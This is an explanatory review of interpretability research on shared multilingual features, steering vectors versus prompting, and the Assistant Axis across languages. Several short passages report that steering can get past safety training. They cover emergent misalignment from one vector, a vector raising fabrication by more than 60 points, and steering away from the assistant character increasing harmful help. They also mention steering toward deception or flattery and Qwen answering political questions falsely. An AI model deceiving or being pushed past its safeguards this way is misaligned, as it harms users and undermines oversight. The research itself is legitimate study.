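In March 2025, Anthropic published a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku in its Transformer Circuits Thread series. The researchers traced how the model completes "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. They used features, which are patterns in a model's activations that a separate program learns to identify. A feature often corresponds to something recognisable, such as smallness or French text.

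They then replaced features to change one part of the question at a time. Replacing the "opposite" features with "synonym" features made the model give a synonym of "small". Replacing the smallness features with heat-related ones made it give the opposite of "hot". Both sets of replacement features came from English prompts, but they also worked in French and Chinese, and the model answered in the right language. Replacing the features that identify the language made the model answer the original question in another language.

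The model could therefore use the same features for a meaning in all three languages. But the "synonym" features had to be made six times as strong as in their original prompt, which suggests they captured only part of how the model represents the task. Of 27 multilingual features, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in the simplified diagrams for all three.

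Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. Short prompts may understate this sharing. Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, compared English paragraphs with French translations and found more overlap in the last sentences than in the first. They describe this result as preliminary and suggest that the model understands the text more fully by the end of a paragraph.

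English still had an advantage in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The shared features for "large" acted more directly on the English word than on the French or Chinese ones, which depended more on additional language-specific features. The researchers describe the representation as multilingual, with English as the default output. A similar arrangement in Llama-2 could explain why the raw logit lens showed "flower". The lens applies the output layer before the Chinese-specific features act, so the English word would score highest even though the meaning is shared.

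### Models with little or no English

Training a model without English tests whether a shared representation depends on that language. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained small models on five languages, with English making up 20% to 90% of the text. They trained another without English, on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese. They studied the models with cross-layer transcoders, programs that find features and estimate how those at one layer affect later ones. The Anthropic researchers had also used one.

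For each feature, Harrasse and colleagues calculated a multilingual score:

H = −Σ pₗ log pₗ

Here pₗ is the share of the feature's activity that occurs in language l. A feature active only in Arabic scores 0, and one equally active in every language gets the highest possible score. In the 12-layer models, average scores were low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again towards the end. The model trained without English showed the same pattern, with its peak in layers 5 and 6. Shared features can therefore form without English, although other languages' features overlapped more with the English ones as the share of English in training rose.

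Harrasse and colleagues also changed the output language. They switched off the features for one language in the last layers and added those for another, taken from a translated prompt. The right word in the new language moved up the model's ranking, but usually reached first place only after further adjustments. These models had at most 178 million weights, far fewer than commercial ones.

Larger models vary widely in how much they share between languages. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (Bogdanov and Huang, 2026) compared the features active in five models as they solved the same school mathematics problems in six languages. In Gemma 3 4B, 87% to 96% of the active features were shared between two languages, compared with 4% to 6% in Llama-3.2-3B. In two Qwen3 models, the share rose from 11–15% at the shallowest layers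 tested to 50–62% at the deepest.

The comparison includes only problems that a model solved in all six languages, which left 60 for Llama and 137 for Gemma. The program that finds the features therefore had less data from Llama, which may explain some of the difference.

Bogdanov and Huang also tested whether features that look alike across languages serve the same function. They trained a second feature-finding program to make activations for the same problem more similar across languages, then swapped the values of shared features between languages. Similarity rose at nearly every layer in all five models. Swaps disturbed the output less than before at all 25 layers tested in the Qwen models, but more at all 16 in Gemma. A high similarity score, like a logit lens reading, is therefore weak evidence of what the model can use.

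### Shared meaning and the choice of prompt language

The interventions show that several models represent simple meanings in a form that works across languages. English often has an advantage when the model turns that meaning into words. This doesn't imply that people should write prompts in English, partly because most of the evidence concerns the next word the model will write, not how well it understands an instruction. The logit lens, for example, showed "flower" just as Llama-2 was about to answer. A model could understand a French instruction perfectly well and still have to overcome a tendency to answer in English.

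If the middle layers do share meaning across languages, a Chinese prompt and an English one can lead to much the same internal state there, and the choice of language matters mainly before and after those layers. Harrasse and colleagues traced their models' weaker performance outside English partly to the tokenizer, which often split Arabic words into fragments that the first layers had to reassemble. They also found that the language-specific features in the last layers were weak. Writing the instructions in English avoids the tokenizer problem for the instructions, but the early layers still have to process an Arabic question, and an Arabic answer still depends on the late features.

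A stable internal language is not reliably associated with better answers. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) tested this by padding prompts with text in Japanese, Chinese or English and using the logit lens to measure how much the internal language shifted between layers. If stability helped, accuracy should have fallen as the shifts grew, giving a correlation near −1. On questions in English about places and culture, with English padding, the correlation was −0.97 for the Japanese model LLM-jp-3 but 0.98 for Gemma 3. Each figure comes from only five amounts of padding, and the measured shift barely changed for Gemma, so the test can't show that stability is irrelevant, but the conflicting results are a reason not to assume that it helps.

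Only tests of models' behavior can settle whether English instructions work better. English instructions helped Llama-2-70B in Liu and colleagues' experiment, but not the newer Gemma, Llama and Qwen models in Zhang and colleagues'. Qian and Scherrer found that English took effect early in models from the same three families, so English can have an internal advantage even in models that English instructions don't help.

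## Activation steering compared with prompting

Copying activations between prompts can change the language or content of a model's answer. Steering vectors also change a model's activations, but they adjust traits of the whole reply, such as brevity or cheerfulness. In a large comparison published in January 2025, prompting worked much better than steering vectors. Newer vectors match or beat prompting on that benchmark, but they tend to make replies stray further from what the user asked.

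### How to build a steering vector

The usual recipe, which Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, follow, starts with pairs of texts that differ in one trait, such as a cheerful and a gloomy version of the same message. They run both texts through the model and record the activation at the last token, at one chosen layer. If aᵢ⁺ is the activation for the cheerful text in pair i and aᵢ⁻ the one for the gloomy text, the steering vector is the average difference over all N pairs:

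v = (1/N) Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

This equals the mean of the cheerful activations minus the mean of the gloomy ones. To steer, they add the vector to the residual stream h at that layer:

h′ = h + λv

The number λ sets the strength, and a negative λ pushes the model away from the trait. Braun and colleagues used 100 pairs for each trait.

An imagined model whose activations have only two numbers shows how this works. Suppose there are two pairs of texts.

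| | Cheerful | Gloomy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | (2, 3) | (−1, 2) | (3, 1) |
| Pair 2 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | (1, −1) |
| Mean | (2, 2) | (0, 2) | (2, 0) |

The differences in the second number cancel out, so v = (2, 0). Suppose the first number tracks cheerfulness and the second tracks how much the text is about the weather. The model is summarising a forecast of rain and has written "Tomorrow will be", and its activation is (−1, 4). For simplicity, the output layer takes this activation directly as input and has only three possible words, "rainy", with the vector (−1, 1), "sunny", with (1, 1), and "hooray", with (2, 0).

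| Strength λ | Activation | Score of "rainy" | Score of "sunny" | Score of "hooray" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−1, 4) | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| 1 | (1, 4) | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | (7, 4) | −3 | 11 | 14 |

At strength 1 the model writes "sunny", which is cheerful but false. At any strength above 2.5 it writes "hooray", because the cheerfulness number is so large that the weather hardly affects the choice of word. If the software adds the vector at every token, the model may well write "hooray" again at the next one.

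Braun and colleagues saw both kinds of failure when they steered 13 open models summarising chats, news and scientific papers. At strengths beyond about 2 in either direction, the models began to invent facts that suited the trait, such as happy events that were not in the article. At still higher strengths, they repeated words associated with the trait. Larger models tolerated stronger vectors. The effect of a strength of 2 depends on the length of the vector, so it varies between studies.

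### Five hundred concepts

*AxBench* (2025), the benchmark on which prompting did so well, tests whether a model can follow an ordinary instruction while working in an unrelated concept. If the instruction is to write a poem and the concept is "terms related to apple trees", the reply should be a poem with apple trees in it. The tests cover two layers in each of two Google models, Gemma-2 2B and Gemma-2 9B, with 500 concepts per layer. Each concept has 144 training examples, half of which contain the concept.

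Another language model gives each reply 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (C), for following the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

If any of the three is 0, the overall score is 0. A fluent reply that keeps mentioning apple trees but ignores the instruction therefore scores 0, whereas an ordinary average would be 1.33.

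For the prompting method, GPT-4o-mini wrote an instruction telling Gemma to include the concept, and the software placed it before the user's request. The other methods included full fine-tuning, LoRA (which trains only a small set of additional weights), mean-difference vectors like the one in the weather example, and features from sparse autoencoders.

A sparse autoencoder is a program that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few of them at a time. Each direction is a feature, and a label such as "apple trees" describes the texts in which it is active. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, explain how to use one as a control. They fix the feature's value at a chosen number α, whatever the text, and rebuild the activation with that value, keeping the part that the autoencoder had failed to capture. If z was the feature's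 original value and d is its direction, the result works out as

h′ = h + (α − z)d

This is a steering vector whose strength adjusts itself so that the feature ends up at the same level at every token.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, reproduce the benchmark's scores for layer 20.

| Method | Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.714 | – |
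| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |

Prompting averaged 0.894 across all four layers. LoReFT, which trains a more flexible edit to the activations, came second with 0.741. Prompting did much better with the larger model, presumably because that model follows instructions better.

The features' low scores are surprising because the concepts came from a list of sparse autoencoder features, so each concept should have had a matching feature. Either features make poor controls or many of the labels were wrong. To test the labels, Jørgensen and Hansen matched features with the tags that people put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", kept the 50 best matches and chose a separate strength for each. These features scored close to LoRA but still below prompting. However, the procedure picked features partly for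 their expected effect on the output, so the result shows that some features work well as controls, but not that a developer will find a good one for a given concept.

AxBench also suits prompting, because a prompt can name a concept such as apple trees exactly, and Gemma's developers trained it to follow such instructions. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticises the benchmark's concepts as often very narrow and not organised by subject or level of detail. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) introduces a vector method that beat prompting in all three models on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion, though prompting still did better on AxBench.

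### Vectors that learn from results

A mean-difference vector captures how two sets of texts differ, but its construction doesn't test whether adding it makes the model write what the researchers want. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, built that test into the training. Their method, RePS, trains the vector to make the steered model prefer a reply with the concept to an ordinary reply, and to reverse that preference when that direction is removed from the activations. At layer 20 the vector scored 0.606 on the 2B model and 0.892 on the 9B model, two to four times as much as mean-difference vectors but less than prompting. A more flexible edit with the same training scored 0.805 on the 2B model, better than prompting, but only 0.757 on the 9B model.

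Heyman and Vandeputte took prompts as their teacher. They ran a model on the same reply twice, with and without an instruction in the prompt, and subtracted the activations token by token. The instruction changed some tokens' activations a great deal and others hardly at all, whereas an ordinary steering vector pushes every token equally hard. Their method, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), lets the push depend on the activation:

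h′ = h + α s(h) v

s(h) = max(0, w · h + b)

A person sets the overall strength α. Training chooses v, w and b to make the steered activations as close as possible to those the prompt produces. With w = (0, 1) and b = −3, for example, the software would add the whole vector to the activation (−1, 4) from the weather example, because s = 4 − 3 = 1. It would add nothing to (−1, 2), because w · h + b is negative there.

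The AxBench scores at layer 20 make it possible to see where the improvement comes from.

| Method | Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference vector, one layer | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Vector trained to imitate prompts, one layer | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| Vectors trained to imitate prompts, all layers | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| PSR, all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |

The methods in the second and third rows steer with the same strength at every token. Imitating prompts and steering at every layer had already closed most of the gap with prompting. Letting the strength vary by token added the last 0.07 to 0.09 points, enough to overtake prompting on the 9B model.

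PSR had an advantage in this comparison, however, because a stronger language model had written its training examples, so it could learn from better replies than Gemma would write when prompted. PSR led because its replies included the concept more fully, but on the 2B model they were noticeably less relevant to the user's request.

The results were closer on personality. Heyman and Vandeputte steered three models towards being evil, flattering or prone to making things up, adjusting the steering strength until the replies were as coherent as prompted ones. On a 100-point scale for the trait, PSR clearly beat prompting only on Qwen2.5-7B, by 83.9 to 71.6. It scored 92.5 against 91.5 for prompting on Llama-3.2-3B, and 96.4 against 95.7 on Llama-3.1-8B.

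For formatting instructions, prompting kept a large lead on the strongest model. The table shows how often replies obeyed the instruction. The version of PSR used here learned from replies instead of activations, an approach that worked better on most of these tasks.

| Model | Prompting | PSR, all layers | Prompting and one-layer PSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 72.5% | 69.0% | 89.8% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 66.8% | 68.7% | 83.2% |
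| Mistral-7B | 61.8% | 61.1% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 85.7% | 71.9% | 93.1% |

Five of the 12 instruction types include a detail, such as the number of sections, that a single vector can't convey, just as the brevity vector couldn't convey an exact limit. Without those five types, PSR beat prompting on three of the four models. PSR therefore does well on requests for more or less of something, but badly on requests that contain a value. Heyman and Vandeputte add in the conference summary of *Steer Like the LLM* that PSR replaces a single instruction, not a full system prompt.

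### What else the vector changes

AxBench measures relevance and fluency but not whether a steered model can still do mathematics or refuse a dangerous request. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods on the same two Gemma models and added tests of knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and safety. The table gives some of their results for the 2B model on English requests. All three columns show changes from the unsteered model on a scale from 0 to 2.

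| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.957 | 0.111 | 0.014 |
| Prompt with fixed wording | 0.765 | 0.304 | 0.019 |
| LoRA | 1.078 | 0.304 | 0.028 |
| PSR, all layers | 1.312 | 0.484 | 0.068 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.314 | 0.265 | 0.260 |

PSR put more of the concept into the replies than either prompt did, but it reduced relevance over four times as much as the better prompt. Some loss is unavoidable, since a reply that says more about a concept such as apple trees has less room for the user's question. That does not explain the results of the mean-difference vector, which reduced fluency far more than the other methods while adding the least of the concept. The prompt's wording also mattered. The fixed prompt added less of the concept than the prompt a language model had tailored to that concept,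 yet it reduced relevance more.

When Yang and colleagues averaged eleven side effects, any steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than the tailored prompt also did more damage, on both models. This doesn't show that prompting is better at every level of the concept, because the prompt had no strength setting and PSR reached levels at which they didn't test prompting. The average also weights every side effect equally, but a developer of a story-writing app may not care if the model gets worse at mathematics.

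Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) found in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* that a steering vector derived from training on one narrow unsafe task can cause harmful replies on unrelated subjects.

### Traits that respond and traits that don't

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B. They built mean-difference vectors at layer 15 and had GPT-4.1 score, from 0 to 100, how strongly each reply showed the behaviour.

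| Behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a general tendency but can't supply knowledge. This makes sense because the steering vector is the same at every token. Extraversion needs roughly the same push throughout a reply, but a model imitating Marie Curie has to mention radium in one sentence and Paris in another. A prompt with Curie's name lets the model recall whatever fits as it writes. Results were mixed for a fifth group, style and format. Steering worked well for double spacing, but a prompt often worked better for writing in capital letters.

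In this experiment, steered responses averaged 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 80 and 88 for prompted responses. Bas and Novak tried steering strengths from 1 to 20, and the target behaviour usually peaked at low or moderate strengths, while quality kept falling as strength increased. If the averages include the strongest settings, they overstate the harm from a well-chosen strength. Steering at a different layer might also have worked better for some behaviours.

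The advantage of steering may be largest in small models. In Braun and colleagues' experiment with news summaries, Llama 1B's summaries had an average sentiment of −0.08 with a neutral prompt and 0.27 with a prompt asking for optimism. With the neutral prompt and a steering vector, average sentiment was 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2. In larger models the two methods were about equally effective, because prompting had improved more with size. The largest model tested had 70 billion weights, and steering could have even less advantage in a model that follows instructions better.

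Safety training can also help a model resist a steering vector. Braun and colleagues could not make summaries toxic at moderate strengths, and at high strengths they mostly got strings of toxic words. But Bas and Novak used a vector to raise a model's tendency to make things up by more than 60 points over prompting. A model may have learned to refuse requests to invent facts without learning to resist a vector that pushes it to do so.

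### Predicting whether a vector will work

A steering vector that makes most replies more cheerful can leave some unchanged and make others gloomier. In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) investigated the cause using Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions about behaviour and personality. Vectors were more reliable when the activation differences between paired examples with and without the trait pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups of activations overlapped little along the vector.

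In the weather example, both differences point roughly the same way as v. If the two cheerful activations were instead (2, 7) and (2, −3), their mean would still be (2, 2), so v would still be (2, 0). But the differences would be (3, 5) and (1, −5), and neither is much like v, which is supposed to represent them both.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, capture this with a signal-to-noise ratio:

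SNR = |v|² / (S⁺ + S⁻)

S⁺ is the average squared distance between the activations with the trait and their mean, and S⁻ is the same measure for the activations without it. The original example gives 4 / (1 + 1) = 2, and the altered one gives 4 / (25 + 1) ≈ 0.15. Across six models and 38 datasets, the ratio correlated at 0.76 with how strongly a model responded to steering, which accounts for just under 60% of the variation.

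Bas and Novak found no such relationship across their 50 behaviours (correlation −0.045). However, they measured the size of the difference between the two groups without dividing by the spread, and that measure is the same for both versions of the example. They also found that vectors built from more examples could be used at higher strengths, even though the difference between the groups shrank, which fits the idea that noise matters more than distance.

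The two studies also define success differently. Bhattarai and Alhanai measured how far a vector shifted the model towards one of two given answers, while Bas and Novak judged free text. A vector could pass the multiple-choice test and still make the model's replies ramble. A high ratio is a good reason to try a vector, but a developer would still need to read what the model writes.

### When to prompt and when to steer

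The best argument for prompting is that a prompt can be exact. A developer can use one to request three sections, name Marie Curie or forbid a particular word, and can change it in seconds. Steering with a vector requires access to the model's activations, which users of commercial models generally lack, as well as example texts for every trait and some trial and error to choose the layer and strength. PSR also requires a prompt that already works, because it learns by imitating one.

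Saving tokens is a weak argument for steering. Wu (2025), in *On representation steering*, calculates that a 100-token instruction takes up about 2.5% of the memory a typical 7-billion-weight model needs for a context of 4,096 tokens, compared with 0.02% for a vector. At 16,384 tokens, the instruction's share falls to about 0.6%. The saving would matter more for a system prompt of several thousand tokens, but PSR can't yet replace prompts of that kind.

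The fine adjustment seen with the brevity vector is a better argument for steering, particularly when a trait, such as cheerfulness, has no natural unit. A developer can raise the strength in small steps and stop before the replies get worse.

Steering succeeds most consistently when a vector is combined with a prompt. Adding one-layer PSR to a written format instruction raised compliance on all four of Heyman and Vandeputte's models. Gemma-2 9B lost almost no coherence (94.8 to 94.6 out of 100), but Mistral-7B fell from 81.5 to 75.5. Braun and colleagues needed a strength of about 1.5 to shift the sentiment of Gemma 12B's summaries by half a point with a vector alone, but only 0.5 when the prompt also asked for that sentiment. At a given strength, the combination harmed quality more than the vector alone, but the lower strength more than made up for this.

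Steering also has an advantage when a user may try to undo the developer's instruction. As the tests of conflicting instructions showed, users can often override a rule in the system prompt by arguing against it, but they can't write a message that removes a vector the software adds at every step. Wu and colleagues trained vectors to keep a model from mentioning a concept, then tested them with prompts designed to get around such restrictions. The vectors kept working under attacks that defeated written instructions. That may justify the work of building a vector for a company that runs its own open model and has one thing it must never discuss.

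## Whether the assistant's character and steering vectors carry over between languages

A steering vector built from text in one language usually has some effect on replies in another, but the effect varies widely, and a strength that suits English may be wrong for Spanish or Swahili. Models also behave somewhat differently in each language without steering, so the same vector can act on a different baseline.

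### Claude's values in 20 languages

Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, from July 2026, covers 309,815 conversations in which users gave Claude a subjective task, such as advising on whether to take a new job. The sample drew equally on three Claude models and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai. Claude marked which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, were present in each conversation. The researchers combined values that tended to appear together into four scales, including one from warmth to rigour and another from deference to caution.

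Claude leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic, where it more often joked with people and affirmed their ideas. In English and Russian it was more rigorous, and more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. It was most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English. Two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might come away with different impressions of how good it is.

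The researchers adjusted for the task, the topic and the values users expressed, which makes it less likely that Hindi speakers simply asked for more encouragement. But the four scales capture only about 15% of the remaining variation. The news site The Decoder notes that Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned the labels, and that Anthropic tested them for language bias but could not fully rule it out. If Sonnet labels a routine polite phrase in Hindi as warmth, Hindi replies will look warmer than they are. Anthropic does not yet know what in the training data causes the differences. It also does not know how many of them users would want, because conversational norms differ between languages too.

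### A persona in English and a reply in Korean

A developer who wants advice that suits Korean users might tell a model, in English, to answer as a native Korean speaker. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, tested whether this produces the same advice as working in Korean. They gave eight models 600 questions about work, friends, relationships and family from an English-language forum, using 12 languages besides English.

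In the first condition, the model received a translated question and answered in that language, and the researchers translated the answer back into English. In the second, the model answered the original English question in English, as a "native speaker" of the other language. The models also had to choose whether to confront the problem directly, withdraw from it, or redirect it, for example through mediation or compromise.

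| Choice | English, no persona | Native-speaker persona in English | Question and answer in the other language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confront | 34.1% | 32.3% | 28.8% |
| Redirect | 52.0% | 53.4% | 57.6% |
| Withdraw | 13.9% | 14.3% | 13.5% |

Using the other language lowered the rate of confrontation by 5.3 percentage points, while the persona lowered it by 1.8. In their written advice, models with the persona used more friendly and positive words but gave less help with planning a conversation or anticipating its consequences. When one user complained that a boyfriend always answers criticism with "I didn't mean to", GPT-5.5 working in Korean suggested telling him that the criticism could help the relationship. With the persona of a Korean speaker writing in English, it suggested telling him to take responsibility.

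A translation program can make a question sound milder than the original, which might explain some of the difference. But the persona led to more confrontation than the language did in most of the 12 languages. When Won and Hu kept only the questions whose translations stayed closest to the English, the direction of the difference didn't change in any of the languages. No Korean speakers answered the questions, so the results don't show which method is closer to what Korean speakers would advise.

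### The Assistant Axis in 31 languages

A model's replies alone can't show whether it has a different character in Korean or expresses the same character through Korean conventions. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a direction in model activations that tracks how close a model is to its usual assistant character, which offers another way to compare these possibilities.

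They had three open models answer 240 questions as each of 275 characters, including a consultant, a bard and a ghost. The models also answered the same questions as themselves. For each character, the researchers averaged the activations across the replies in which the model fully played the part. The axis is then an ordinary mean-difference vector:

axis = average activation as itself − average activation as other characters

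Roles such as consultant and reviewer lie towards the assistant end, and roles such as bard and ghost lie towards the other. When Lu and colleagues steered the models away from the assistant end, they more readily took on other identities. With stronger steering, the models often began to write in a mystical or theatrical style.

All of this was in English. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) built a separate axis for each of 31 languages from layer 32 activations in Qwen3-32B. They used a random sample of 30 characters and 50 questions, which GPT-5.6 Sol translated from English.

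To compare the axes, they used cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, whatever their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

| Axes compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| English with English, two separate runs | 0.969 |
| Spanish with English | 0.911 |
| High-resource languages with English, average | 0.846 |
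| Medium-resource languages with English, average | 0.777 |
| Chinese with English | 0.621 |
| Low-resource languages with English, average | 0.577 |
| Swahili with English | 0.378 |
| Swahili with Swahili, two separate runs | 0.886 |

Random variation between runs explains little of the gap between Swahili and English. If the noise in each run is independent, dividing by the square root of the two repeat scores roughly removes it:

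0.378 / √(0.969 × 0.886) ≈ 0.41

The small sample of characters isn't the reason either, since the English axis from that sample had a similarity of 0.964 with the axis that Lu and colleagues published. Consistent mistranslations could still matter, because they would affect every run and no native speakers checked the translations.

### What one unit of steering becomes

Cosine similarity also gives the distance that a push along one axis covers along another. Suppose activations have only two numbers, the English axis is (1, 0) and the Swahili axis is (0.378, 0.926). Both vectors have length 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.378. Steering one unit along the English axis adds (1, 0) to the activation. Projecting that change onto the Swahili axis gives

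(1, 0) · (0.378, 0.926) = 0.378

so the activation moves 0.378 units along the Swahili axis. It also moves √(1 − 0.378²) ≈ 0.926 units at right angles to it. The same push moves 0.911 units along the Spanish axis and only 0.412 at right angles.

A developer could steer about 2.6 times as hard to get a full unit of movement along the Swahili axis, but that would also produce about 2.4 units of movement at right angles to the axis. This extra movement might do nothing, help, or disturb the reply. The projection can't show which, because it measures distance and not behaviour.

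A similarity of 0.378 is still well above chance, since two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would almost always score close to 0. Yoo and colleagues also examined the axes with a Jacobian lens, a probe that resembles the logit lens but accounts for the average effect of the later layers. In 30 of the 31 languages, the top word for the assistant end was "recommendations", "policies", "activities", "actions" or "subsidies". Most of the axes therefore seem to have something in common, even where their directions differ a lot.

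### Resource level and the Chinese exception

Languages with more text on the web tended to have axes closer to the English one. Yoo and colleagues found that a language's share of pages in Common Crawl, a large public collection of web text, had a correlation of 0.774 with its axis's similarity to the English axis and 0.904 with its axis's length. A longer axis means that the model's activations when it speaks as itself are further from its activations when it plays other characters.

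Part of the reason may be that Qwen was worse at playing characters in low-resource languages. It fully played the part in 82% of replies in high-resource languages but only 38% in low-resource ones. The results hardly changed when Yoo and colleagues used every reply, so having fewer replies to average is not the explanation. But this check included replies that had been excluded because the model stayed an assistant, so it can't rule out an effect of poor role-playing.

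The tokenizer is another possible cause. The more tokens a language needed per character of text, the less its axis resembled the English one, with a correlation of −0.875. When Yoo and colleagues put tokens per character and share of web pages into one statistical model, each still predicted similarity to the English axis, but only the share of web pages predicted the axis's length. A language's closeness to English in basic vocabulary made no significant difference once they accounted for web text.

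The link with resource level also appeared in Gemma 2 27B (correlation 0.834) and, less strongly, in Llama 3.3 70B (0.482). However, the size of the gap depends partly on the method. When Yoo and colleagues contrasted the assistant with just five characters very unlike it, the average similarity between English and low-resource languages rose from 0.577 to 0.713.

Chinese does not fit the pattern. It has one of the largest shares of web text, yet its axis is less similar to the English one than that of any other high-resource language. The Chinese axis also differs from the other languages' axes in general. Its average similarity to the other 29 is 0.509, while those 29 average 0.785 with one another. It is also the longest axis, at 28.25 against 23.17 for English, so Qwen separates its own character from others more sharply in Chinese than in English, but along a different direction.

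Yoo and colleagues suggest that rule-following may be a stronger part of the Chinese assistant's character, because Qwen3 models decline some political questions in Chinese or answer them falsely. As support, they note that the Jacobian lens linked the assistant end of the Chinese axis with "adherence", but this is weak evidence because two sexual words ranked higher. Testing the idea properly would require access to Qwen's training data or a comparison with a model trained differently in Chinese.

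### English thresholds and the choice of axis

A fixed vector pushes every reply, including those that need no correction. Lu and colleagues proposed activation capping to avoid this. It sets a floor on an activation's position along the axis and acts only when the position falls below it. If e is the axis scaled to length 1 and τ is the floor, then

h′ = h + max(0, τ − h · e) e

As a made-up example, suppose the floor is 10, an ordinary English reply scores 12 and an ordinary Swahili reply scores 6. The method would leave the English reply alone but raise the Swahili one by 4, even if the model was behaving normally in both.

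Yoo and colleagues found that a floor set in English would have this effect in all 30 other languages. On average, the model's ordinary activations were above the floor only in English, and they tended to be furthest below it in low-resource languages. Part of the shortfall may be due to scale, since activation vectors also tend to be longer in high-resource languages. The researchers measured where activations fell relative to the floor but didn't apply it to any replies, so we don't know whether the extra push would make Swahili replies safer, less fluent or neither.

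They also tested steering itself, on harmful requests in nine languages. Without steering, Qwen gave clear and useful help in 51.1% of cases. Steering towards the assistant end cut this to 22.9% at a strength of 0.75, and steering away raised it to 57.7% at −0.5. When they steered away, using each language's own axis produced 2.1 percentage points more harmful help than using the English axis. When they steered towards the assistant, the own-language axis prevented slightly more harm, but the difference was statistically significant at only one strength, where it was 1.8 points.

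If only movement along a language's own axis mattered, the English axis should have been much weaker in languages like Swahili. The small difference suggests that much of the effect comes from what the axes share, or that movement off a language's own axis also changes behaviour. The gap may be larger in Swahili than the average, because the nine languages include several whose axes are probably much closer to English. Even 2.1 points is not negligible, since steering away raised the rate by only 6.6 points at −0.5. Refusal may carry over more evenly, since Yoo and colleagues cite work that found nearly parallel refusal directions in 14 languages, although they also cite weaker transfer to four African languages.

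### Metaphors from another language

Idioms and metaphors depend heavily on the words of a particular language, so a steering vector for them might work poorly in other languages. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested this in English, Chinese, Bengali, Spanish, Italian and German. The researchers built vectors from the difference between figurative sentences and plain image captions in the same language, then asked four models to continue other plain captions, without mentioning style.

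Vectors from another language raised the share of continuations with the intended figure of speech from 12.1% to 20.4%, averaged over 408 comparisons. The gain was 17.2 percentage points for metaphor, about 5 for idiom and irony, and only 1 for sarcasm. In one case, a vector built from German metaphors led Qwen3-8B to call a kitchen the "heart of the home" in English. The vector evidently made the model more likely to choose an English metaphor, without carrying over German phrases.

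To find out what the languages share, Liu and colleagues averaged the vectors from all the languages except the one being written. They also removed that shared direction from the language's own vector. If v is the language's own vector and m is the average of the others, scaled to length 1, what remains is

r = v − (v · m) m

This subtracts the component of v along m. The researchers then rescaled the remainder so that every vector had the same steering strength. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B produced the intended figure of speech.

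| Language of the text | No steering | Own vector | Average of the other languages' vectors | Remainder of own vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10.2% | 21.9% | 29.8% | 8.6% |
| Spanish | 5.4% | 12.9% | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| German | 7.8% | 20.2% | 27.7% | 11.4% |
| Chinese | 14.7% | 28.0% | 28.7% | 24.2% |
| Italian | 7.6% | 23.2% | 16.7% | 19.5% |
| Bengali | 1.1% | 2.9% | 0.2% | 1.5% |

In English and Spanish, the shared part accounted for the whole effect, and the remainder did worse than no steering. In Italian, the remainder worked better than the shared part, so some of an Italian vector's effect seems to be specific to Italian. Across all four models, the average of the other vectors matched or beat the language's own vector in 15 of 24 cases, and the remainder was weaker than the language's own vector in all 24.

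The shared part may not be purely about metaphor or irony. In a smaller test on English and Chinese, vectors for other figures of speech also raised the rate of the intended figure. Some of the shared part could therefore be a general literary style that would distinguish any figurative sentence from an image caption.

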